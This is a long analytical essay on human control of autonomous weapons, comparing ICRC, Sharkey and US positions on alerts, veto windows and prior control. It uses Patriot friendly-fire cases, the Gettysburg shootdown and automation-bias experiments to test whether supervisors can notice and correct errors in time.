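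This policy is under revision. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so this section describes the 2023 rules. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions while keeping the basic framework.

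NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine envisages a shift from humans starting actions to AI starting them while humans monitor, and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts may be accurate, since the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present. But a person who monitors actions started by AI is at level 4 at best on Sharkey's scale.

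### Orders for situations nobody can supervise

The Australian philosopher Kate Devitt takes the idea of prior control further in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) by proposing advance control directives. These are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients decide what treatment they want if they later become unable to choose. Before deployment, people would deliberate about what an autonomous weapon may do in specified circumstances and formally authorise it. Devitt intends the directives for engagements too fast for anyone to follow and for those so slow that nobody could stay alert.

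An advance control directive for the base's gun might authorise it to fire on rockets and mortar rounds at any hour, but forbid it to fire on anything the size of an aircraft without approval, or into the northern sector whenever a medical flight is due. The commander would sign it after taking legal advice. If the gun then shot down a helicopter, investigators could learn much more from the directive than from an officer who missed a three-second countdown. They could see whether the gun had broken its instructions or followed bad ones, and who had approved them.

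The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient gives instructions about her own body, whereas a commander authorises harm to other people, who haven't agreed to anything. A doctor can also consider what the patient would have wanted when something happens that she didn't foresee. If a parachutist appears and a gun's orders mention helicopters and rockets but not parachutists, the gun will apply its target profiles because it can't consider what the commander would have wanted.

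### Objections to relying on prior control

Under the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, commanders exercise meaningful control while planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that everything a commander decides before activation depends on a prediction. They accept that the approach can work when commanders know in advance what and where the target is, but it helps much less when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity. A state has a continuing duty to take care to spare civilians, and if none of its personnel can influence the weapon after launch, they can't act on that duty when circumstances change.

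The United States also maintains that autonomy creates no gap in responsibility, because commanders and operators answer for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they choose. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that criminal responsibility usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. If a weapon behaves in a way nobody expected, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may each be able to show that they lacked the required state of mind. An advance control directive could narrow this gap by recording what the commander knew and authorised, though it can't create an intention he didn't have.

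Prior control also works only if institutions carry it out. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved with a different Pentagon AI weapon or tool. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

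We can't conclude much about the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects from such small numbers. Some of the ten were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and "don't know" isn't the same as "no". But an army that relies on decisions made before activation instead of an alert needs people who can explain how it will find out if those decisions were wrong.

Faster procurement could weaken the same safeguards. A week after the presidential memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defense secretary how he would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement. Shorter testing should worry supporters of prior control most, because without good tests a commander can't predict what the weapon will do within the limits he sets.

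### A ship's gun facing a missile

A Phalanx gun is running in autonomous mode when its radar detects a missile coming towards the ship. The gun has to fire within a few seconds. An operator in the hull can abort the engagement with a switch.

By Sharkey's standard this is unacceptable. The operator is at level 4 if he has time to veto and at level 5 if he doesn't. Requiring his approval would move him only to level 3, and the missile might hit the ship before he finished the deliberation that level 1 requires. Sharkey could argue that sailors should accept some risk to keep humans in control of the use of force, but few navies would agree. Most of his reasons concern targets whose status is ambiguous, such as the man with the rifle. They are weaker for an object approaching a warship at the speed of a missile, although it might still be a friendly aircraft.

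The same shortage of time affects the ICRC's guaranteed alert. An alert sent when the radar first detects the missile might come early enough, but one sent just before firing would not. The ICRC could still accept the gun because it also considers limits on tasks, targets and surroundings. A gun that fires only at missiles on the open sea is close to the narrow case it regards as least troubling. Amoroso and Tamburrini list the Phalanx among the weapons for which level 4 may be acceptable.

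In the United States' view, the captain exercised judgement when he switched the gun to autonomous mode, set its speed limits and checked what else was flying nearby. The abort switch remains useful because it lets the operator stop the gun after a first mistake.

Everyone except Sharkey can therefore accept this gun, but mostly because of what it shoots at and where. The alert adds little, since turning it off would only take away a few seconds that the operator could hardly have used.

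### A loitering munition over a town

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, which circles over a town for two hours looking for armoured vehicles. When it finds one, it alerts an operator, who has 20 seconds to veto the attack.

No missile is about to hit anyone here, and the munition can circle again if the operator needs another minute. Its designers or the army chose the 20-second limit, perhaps because a vehicle might drive under cover. The ICRC's guarantee is therefore much easier to meet than on the ship. But the town makes the decision harder, because the operator has to judge whether the vehicle is military, who is in the houses beside it, and whether the expected harm to them would be excessive. The ICRC holds that more complex surroundings call for more direct human control, so even a long window might not satisfy it.

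Sharkey would reject both the veto window and an approval request, and in most cases Amoroso and Tamburrini would too. Their model points towards level 1 or 2 here because the munition loiters, hunts for targets that nobody identified beforehand, and operates where civilians are present. The operator would have to look at the candidate targets and choose one herself. The munition could still alert her when it had found some, but she would then start deliberating without a countdown.

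American policy doesn't prohibit the munition, but justifying it would be difficult. The comparison with artillery fails because a town, unlike a headquarters complex, is not a military objective as a whole. The exemption for defensive weapons doesn't apply, so a new weapon of this kind would generally need senior review. The commander would have to predict at launch what the streets would look like for the next two hours. He could end the mission before the market opens at eight, but he couldn't set a limit to avoid a funeral he didn't know about. The munition would be easier to justify if it attacked only enemy radars that it recognised by their signals, although someone might still be standing next to a radar.

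An alert can be more useful in the town case than on the ship, because the supervisor has time to answer it and a reason to say no. The three views also disagree most in the town case about whether her answer would amount to control.

### Where the views part

The ICRC, Sharkey and the US government disagree first about time. The ICRC's suggestion works only if designers can give a person enough time before every attack. When that isn't possible, Sharkey concludes that the weapon shouldn't attack, while the US government concludes that people should make the decision earlier. How often there is enough time depends on sensors, weapons and human reactions, all of which engineers can measure.

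They also disagree about human judgement. If operators who receive an alert mostly approve what the machine proposes, even with several minutes to decide, approval requests are a poor safeguard, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would have to reconsider their exceptions at level 3. Sharkey's blanket rejection of level 3 would be hard to defend if a good interface and proper training let operators catch most of the machine's errors.

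Finally, they disagree about whether the law requires that a person be able to intervene after activation. Sharkey holds that control requires the ability to abort the attack, and Amoroso and Tamburrini connect the ability to abort to the duty to take precautions. The United States denies that human control is an end in itself, and assigns the legal judgements to the commander who decides to use the weapon. If the law does require that a person be able to intervene, an army can't substitute tighter limits and better testing, however well they work.

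## Is there enough time to act on an alert?

An alert lets a supervisor stop an attack only if she can respond before the attack becomes irrevocable. She has to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide what to do and give a command, which the weapon then has to carry out. If she is far away, the link delays both the alert and her command. She has enough time only if:

noticing + link delay + understanding + deciding + execution < time until the attack is irrevocable

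A supervisor cannot stop a gun's attack once the shells leave the barrel. If the weapon is a missile that can be aborted in flight, the supervisor has a little longer.

### A worked example

Suppose the base lies on a flat coast, and the army adds to its guns a battery of interceptor missiles with a radar on a 15-metre mast. The curvature of the Earth hides a missile flying five metres above the water until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 83 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes 28 seconds. If an interceptor needs 15 seconds to launch and reach the target, a person has 68 seconds to respond to the slow missile and 13 to respond to the fast one.

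The table compares three officers, using assumed response times.

| Seconds (assumed) | Watching beside the battery | Watching remotely | Called from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Link delay | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Understanding | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Deciding | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Execution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **10** | **25** |
| Left over, slow missile | 60 | 58 | 43 |
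| Left over, fast missile | 5 | 3 | 12 too late |

All three officers have plenty of time to respond to the slow missile, but only the two who are already watching can respond to the fast one. Whether an officer is already watching matters much more than the link between the officer and the battery. The officer called from another task runs out of time if the missile flies faster than 625 metres per second, while the limit for the other two is at least 1,000 metres per second.

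The missile is below the horizon, so a more sensitive radar wouldn't help the operator. To give her the 12 more seconds she needs, the radar would have to detect the fast missile at 36 kilometres, which would take a mast about 42 metres high or a radar on an aircraft.

The example is also optimistic because it assumes that the alert sounds as soon as the radar detects the missile. If the software needs five seconds to classify the track, the officer beside the battery has just enough time to respond to the fast missile, and the remote officer is two seconds late. When several alerts arrive at once, the officer has to deal with all of them in the same amount of time. If the officer called from another task needs 25 seconds for the first slow missile and 10 for each one after it, she can deal with at most five in 68 seconds.

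### What a late answer costs

When the officer answers 12 seconds late, the battery has already taken its default action. If it needed the officer's approval to fire, it holds fire and the missile hits the base, whereas a battery that fires unless the officer vetoes it destroys the missile.

Suppose the contact is a friendly jet that the software has classified as a missile. It flies at 300 metres per second and appears from behind a hill 8.4 kilometres away, which again leaves 13 seconds. If the operator doesn't respond in time, the battery holds fire under an approval request but fires on the jet under a veto window. Delay therefore risks a missed defence under an approval request and a wrong attack under a veto window.

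A veto window gives her the full 13 seconds only if the battery waits until the last useful moment to launch. If it launches as soon as it has a target, she may have almost no time. But waiting leaves the battery no time for a second shot if the first one misses.

### Taking over a car

Partly automated cars raise a similar problem. When the software reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over, much like an exception alert. In a simulator, researchers can give a volunteer something to read while the car drives itself, then sound a tone and time how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer.

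In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on experience with older automated systems to warn against expecting drivers to drop whatever they are doing and take control quickly and smoothly. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. Freedburg (2017) writes that Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets have all killed people because their operators couldn't switch fast enough from monitoring to control.

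Like a driver who looks up from a book, an officer who looks up from a maintenance form has to rebuild situational awareness before she can respond sensibly. But her task is harder in several ways. The driver can see the road through the windscreen, whereas the officer sees only symbols or a camera picture. Braking is familiar and often safe even if the driver hasn't fully understood the danger. Stopping the battery is the wrong response if the contact is a real missile, so reacting fast is of little use to the officer unless she identifies the contact correctly. A simulator that times the first touch of the brake therefore measures something closer to her noticing and execution times than to her whole response. She may also face an enemy who is trying to deceive her, which drivers rarely do.

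The spread of response times matters as much as the average. Suppose half of the officer's responses take less than 20 seconds, but a few take more than a minute, so her average is 25 seconds. The lognormal distribution is a common model for response times like these. If hers follow it, she would miss the 68-second deadline about once in 30 alerts, even though it is nearly three times her average. She would also meet the 13-second deadline about one time in four. A test that reported only her average would show neither result.

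### A Tornado over Kuwait

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and official findings on both incidents followed in 2004. Patriot is useful for comparing approval and veto because it can work either way. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort the missile in flight.

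Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March (early on 23 March in Kuwait), a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun to descend towards his base.

The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The descending Tornado had matched the software's criteria for such a missile, which were broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The crew sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

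The crew had about one minute to decide. That is more than twice the 25 seconds assumed for an officer called from another task, and these soldiers were already at their screens. The extra time didn't prevent the loss of the Tornado, because they had little information to check. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

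The British inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had held fire for longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is about to hit its radar has a strong reason not to wait, and Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The US military attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), but the British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the classification criteria, the crew's training and the planned flight routes. The British list is more useful for judging alerts, because a working transponder would have saved this aircraft but wouldn't have given the crew any other way to recognise a mistake.

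It's unclear which mode the battery was in. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they approved the attack, but Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. In either mode, the crew had a minute, which was enough time to prevent the attack.

### An F/A-18 over Iraq

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no battery could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The second shootdown happened while this safe default was in force.

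On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Radar interference, in Hawley's account, produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. He didn't know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near where the missile should have been, found White's jet instead, and killed him.

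The official summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. Each report made the crews and the command centre more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

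The two accounts partly agree, since Hawley regards the order to ready the launchers as equivalent to an order to fire. They disagree about what was on the screens. If the batteries had detected White's jet, a closer look at its speed and path might have exposed the mistake. If the track was false, there was no aircraft at that position to identify, and more time might have helped only if the track vanished. Hawley had access to people and documents from the Army's inquiry, but he was writing 14 years later. His earlier *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) describes the jet as misclassified and doesn't mention a false track in its summary of the incident.

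Investigators also disagreed with Hawley about whether anyone could have stopped the missile after launch. The Army's board decided that the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a further finding that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details. In the end, a military spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

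### One minute of panic

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre later asked Hawley's laboratory, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the crews' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley took the panic to be the crew rushing to regain situational awareness. He said that people who have been monitoring an automated system notice problems later and take longer to act than people who have been operating it throughout. Even a crew that never leaves its screens would therefore need more of its time budget to understand the situation.

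Hawley traces the problem to decisions the Army made long before 2003. Patriot's designers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for people to run each engagement, and the Army came to rely on the automation. It then shortened training and put less experienced soldiers at the controls. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

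The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defense secretary, found that Patriot's automation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low error rate could lead Patriot to shoot down a friendly aircraft. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight interceptions confirmed and a ninth probable.

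The totals also show how hard it is to choose a default. Patriot units fired at 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft. If nobody had answered the alerts, a veto window would have produced the same nine interceptions and two wrong attacks, while an approval request would have saved both aircraft but let all nine missiles through. On these numbers, the approval request would have been the better default only if losing one aircraft was more than four and a half times as bad as letting one missile through. Eleven cases are too few to set a policy by, and they leave out any contacts that crews decided not to attack. Still, commanders who feared chemical warheads might well have chosen the veto window.

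The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists some changes to Patriot: better classification software and satellite radios that connect battalions to higher headquarters. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended that all aircrews check their transponders with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure. According to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But the Army didn't make training much longer, and in later tests crews still made similar mistakes, especially in situations they hadn't practised.

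### Nearly five minutes in the Red Sea

A more recent shootdown gives some idea of how long people can take to stop a mistaken attack. Late on 21 December 2024 GMT, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. The cruiser's captain had decided to shoot, so the attack was not autonomous. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the watch team didn't know the system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed.

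At 11:25 p.m. a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that a supposed enemy missile had friendly markings. Then a voice came over the radio: "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the inquiry found the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone also reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

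The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order after five minutes was far too late for either jet. This was a single night with failing equipment after an enemy attack, so five minutes shouldn't replace the 25 seconds in the time budget. But the message was extremely clear, and experienced people were on duty to receive it. An alert on a screen may be less clear than a pilot's voice, and an officer who has just arrived at the screen knows less about the situation than they did.

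### Buying time in advance

Supporters of prior control could reply that an army can make some decisions before an alert, by setting limits on the weapon or giving it a safe default. The US directive already makes a special case of supervised defences against attacks that leave little time to respond.

Tighter limits would probably have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry thought that the software's criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. If the descending jet hadn't matched them, the screen wouldn't have shown an incoming missile, and the crew wouldn't have had to make a decision within a minute. Planners could also have routed returning aircraft around the batteries. Both measures are set up in advance, so they take none of the crew's time during an alert. But narrower criteria may exclude a real missile that intelligence officers didn't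 know about, and a safe route doesn't protect pilots who can't follow it.

Holding fire by default gives the supervisor more time only when waiting does little harm, which isn't the case against a real missile. The launchers on standby show another weakness of this default. Standby prevented a launch only until a threat appeared, and then the officer took the launchers off standby to get ready.

After White's death, the Air Force went further and forbade Patriot units to fire at anything without its specific approval. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, and that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley doesn't oppose automation in such cases, and thinks that people who try to control each engagement too closely could be overwhelmed by a large missile attack.

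An abort command can give the officer more time without giving up the defence. Suppose she can cancel the launch, or abort the interceptor in flight, until one second before impact. If the battery starts its launch by default after 13 seconds and the interceptor reaches the misclassified jet 15 seconds later, she has 27 seconds instead of 13 to save the jet. That is comfortable for an officer who is already watching, but an officer called from another task would have only two seconds to spare. Either officer would also have to abort a missile that she may believe is protecting her.

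Calling her earlier would save about as much time, and would also help with approval requests. If she is called to the screen two minutes early, because of reports of an enemy launch or a busier sky, she can understand most of the situation before she has to decide, and may need 10 seconds instead of 25. The army would have to accept many calls that lead to no decision. But the crew that fired on the Tornado were already at their screens. They lacked the second identification code and a direct line to headquarters.

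## Do supervisors notice errors and judge them well?

A supervisor who has enough time can still let a mistaken attack go ahead. She may not notice that anything is wrong, which psychologists call an error of omission. For example, she might do nothing when a gun locks on to a helicopter because no alarm has sounded. She may also look at the contact and accept the machine's identification despite evidence against it, which is an error of commission. She would make this error if the screen labelled the contact a drone and she approved the attack even though the camera showed a helicopter's rotor.

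The main danger for supervisors who have to watch continuously is that they will miss an error. This danger is probably worst under remote supervision, because the officer spends a long shift watching screens that almost always show nothing unusual. Under supervision through alerts, the officer is more likely to defer to the machine, because the officer first learns of a contact from an alert that already labels it.

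### Watching for rare mistakes

During the Second World War the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to find out why British radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and to press a key on the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. Sessions lasted two hours, but the volunteers were already missing more of the double jumps after half an hour. Their task was duller than watching a radar console, and missing a jump had no consequences for them. But like supervisors, they rarely saw anything that required action.

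People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target object. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. The supervisor of a gun that misclassifies one contact in 100 would be looking for similarly rare errors.

An automated aid can make people watch even less carefully. *Automation*, a report on decision aids, describes an experiment in which some participants worked unaided and others had an aid that was right about 88 per cent of the time. The aid failed on six events, which implies that there were about 50 in all.

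| Accuracy | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 84% | 89% |
| The six events on which the aid failed | 97% | 65% |
| The other events (calculated) | 82% | 92% |

The aid improved performance overall, but on the events it got wrong, people who had it made mistakes 35 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people without it. These events were easy for people working unaided, so the aided participants probably could have handled them correctly too but weren't paying enough attention.

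The same figures give a rough idea of how reliable an aid has to be. It added about 10 percentage points when it worked and cost 32 when it failed. If r is the share of events it gets right, it breaks even when

10 × r = 32 × (1 − r)

which gives an r of about 76 per cent. This assumes that people would trust a worse aid just as much, which they might not. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reached a similar figure in 2007 by pooling 20 studies of imperfect aids. Below a reliability of about 70 per cent, people generally did better with no aid at all.

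An army shouldn't treat 70 per cent as a pass mark for alerts about weapons. The figure is the share of all cases that an aid classifies correctly, which can be high even when most of the aid's alerts are false. Every mistake also counts equally towards it, although shooting down a helicopter is much worse than wasting a minute on a false alarm.

Greater reliability doesn't solve the problem either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut a gun's wrong classifications from ten to two, but the officer supervising it now trusts it more and catches only 50 per cent of them instead of 80. One wrong attack gets past her instead of two, so the gun is still safer than before, but a general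 who assumed she would still catch 80 per cent would expect an average of only 0.4 wrong attacks.

### What alerts change

Alerts seem to ease Mackworth's problem, because the officer can do other work until one sounds. However, people soon learn how often an alarm is right. In experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants answered an alarm about as often as it had proved true. If 11 out of 12 alerts were false, an officer who did this would answer only one in 12, and she would miss nearly all the real errors if she couldn't tell in advance which alerts mattered. A real officer would presumably answer more often, since ignoring an alert could kill someone, but she may not examine each one properly.

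Because the officer relies on alerts instead of watching continuously, she also lacks the situational awareness that Gaube and colleagues consider necessary for a safe handover. She has little to check the label on her screen against, so it is easiest to believe it. Alerts can therefore reduce errors of omission but make errors of commission more likely.

### Choosing a Tomahawk

One of the best-known experiments on deferring to a weapon's software involved the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile. The Navy was developing a version that a controller could redirect in flight, and expected to launch up to 128 missiles in a single strike. If a new target appeared, the controller would have to decide quickly which missile to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend a missile.

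The participants were 64 engineering undergraduates at the University of Virginia, who had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz. Each student received a printed grid of missiles and targets and circled the missile to redirect. The students did this once with the computer's advice and once without. The advice used shaded circles to rank three possible missiles from worst to best. For half the students, the researchers added intelligence that the computer's formula couldn't take into account, which made its top choice wrong.

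Students decided significantly faster with the advice. The advice didn't significantly change their overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but those with wrong advice gave significantly more wrong answers than those with right advice (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain show the number of wrong answers only in a bar chart and don't state an error rate. They concluded that the display might encourage automation bias. In their next prototype, the computer listed the missiles that could reach a target but recommended none.

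The result is weaker evidence of bias than it is reputed to be. Wrong advice always came with an extra piece of intelligence, which made the problem harder because students had to notice and apply it. Some might have got this harder problem wrong even without advice, so the fair comparison is with students who faced the same problem unaided. Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test doesn't establish cause and effect.

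The students chose a missile for a target that somebody else had already selected, so they did not decide whether to attack anyone. They also worked on paper, with no danger and no long watch. Sharkey uses a Tomahawk experiment to argue against approval requests, his level 3. But in the students' experiment the computer ranked several options and a person chose, which is his level 2. If the experiment shows bias, it is evidence against a level of control that he could accept.

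### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a much larger study, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft, and parts of the picture were hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

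People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for those with a little more background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among beginners, but the fall to 16 per cent is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Participants also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and slightly less often if they had done well when practising.

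These figures measure reliance on advice and don't distinguish between correcting a mistake after good advice and being misled by bad advice. Kahn and colleagues separated the two outcomes when they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated participants aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey.

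When the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to reveal the error, the cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. (The paper also gives 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are lower because they include trials in which the AI was right.) Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people trust AI to the right degree, but say they can't prove it.

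There are other possible explanations. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI had become much more familiar. They also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians managed 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. A person who can't tell two aircraft apart isn't necessarily biased if he takes advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it may not remove the whole difference. The cadets' result also rests on only 20 occasions when one of them followed wrong advice.

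Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The figure probably overstates this distrust, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. The number of trials is about what one would expect if every easy round with AI advice were counted.

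The aircraft test resembles air defence in some ways, since participants had to tell friend from enemy within seconds. But it took the cadets only about 12 minutes, too short a time for attention to fade, and they weren't under fire. It also couldn't measure errors of omission, because the advice always appeared on the screen with a prompt to respond.

### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first experiment put 135 people in charge of a simulated armed drone. Each participant saw eight pictures of places, one at a time for 0.65 seconds each, and each marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "civilian". One of the pictures then came back without its symbol. The participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried, hear a humanlike robot's opinion,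 answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. According to UC Merced, where some of the researchers work, participants had seen images of civilians and of the devastation after a drone strike before they began.

The robot disagreed with participants half the time, at random. When it did, they changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. But they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. If they had been equally likely to change either, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it beforehand (66 out of 100) than those who changed it (49).

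The link with confidence matters for alerts, because an officer who has just looked up from other work is likely to be unsure. But the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in combat. Holbrook and colleagues write that they didn't intend to model how the military identifies targets. Participants couldn't look at the evidence again, as an officer might with a camera, and they never learned whether their decisions had been correct. The robot was right only half the time, and no army would knowingly use an adviser that unreliable. If participants wrongly assumed that the robot was better than they were, it was reasonable for them to defer to it.

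In the aircraft and drone experiments, people gave their own answer before they received any advice. An officer who gets an alert usually sees the machine's answer first and may never form her own opinion, so these experiments could underestimate how often she would defer to it.

### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, who helped to run the Tomahawk experiment, warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that decision aids can create ethical problems, particularly in military use. She uses the term "moral buffer" for the distance that a computer can put between people and the consequences of their actions. An officer who clicks "approve" may feel less responsible, as if the software made the decision and she only processed it.

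A moral buffer differs from automation bias, in which the officer believes that the machine is right. With a moral buffer, she may have doubts but feel that resolving them isn't her job, because any mistake would be the machine's. Showing her how often the machine is wrong might correct a false belief, but it wouldn't make her feel responsible.

The drone experiment offers mixed evidence on whether participants let the robot decide for them. Those who changed their answer to agree with the robot were no more confident afterwards (48 out of 100) than before (49). They went along with it without being sure it was right, as one would expect if they were letting it decide. But participants who thought the robot was intelligent deferred to it more often, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that participants trusted its competence. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian"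 to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot's advice hadn't removed their reluctance to kill.

A more direct test is to hold people accountable for their decisions and see whether they check the machine more carefully. Linda Skitka and colleagues did this with an automated monitoring task in 2000, and participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. This fits the idea of a moral buffer, although accountability may simply make people try harder. As a simple safeguard, an army could record who approved each attack and what was on the screen at the time, and ask officers to explain a sample of their decisions.

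### Training and design

Training seems to work better against deference than against inattention. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues taught participants about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. This training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Working in pairs reduced neither, so adding a second officer at the same screen may achieve little. Very short courses might increase reliance on AI, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with almost none. But their study didn't train anyone, and the people who knew more may have differed in other ways.

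Pilots train for years and still make such mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interface design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users. It recommends keeping designs consistent, especially in systems that will be upgraded, and explaining any changes to people who know the old version.

Having the computer present information without recommending an action is a promising change. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with an aid did better than pilots without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft and let the pilot decide how to respond. For the officer, this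 could mean seeing a contact's camera picture, speed and route before learning that the software has classified it as a drone. This would take her longer, so it suits a loitering munition better than a gun defending against a missile.

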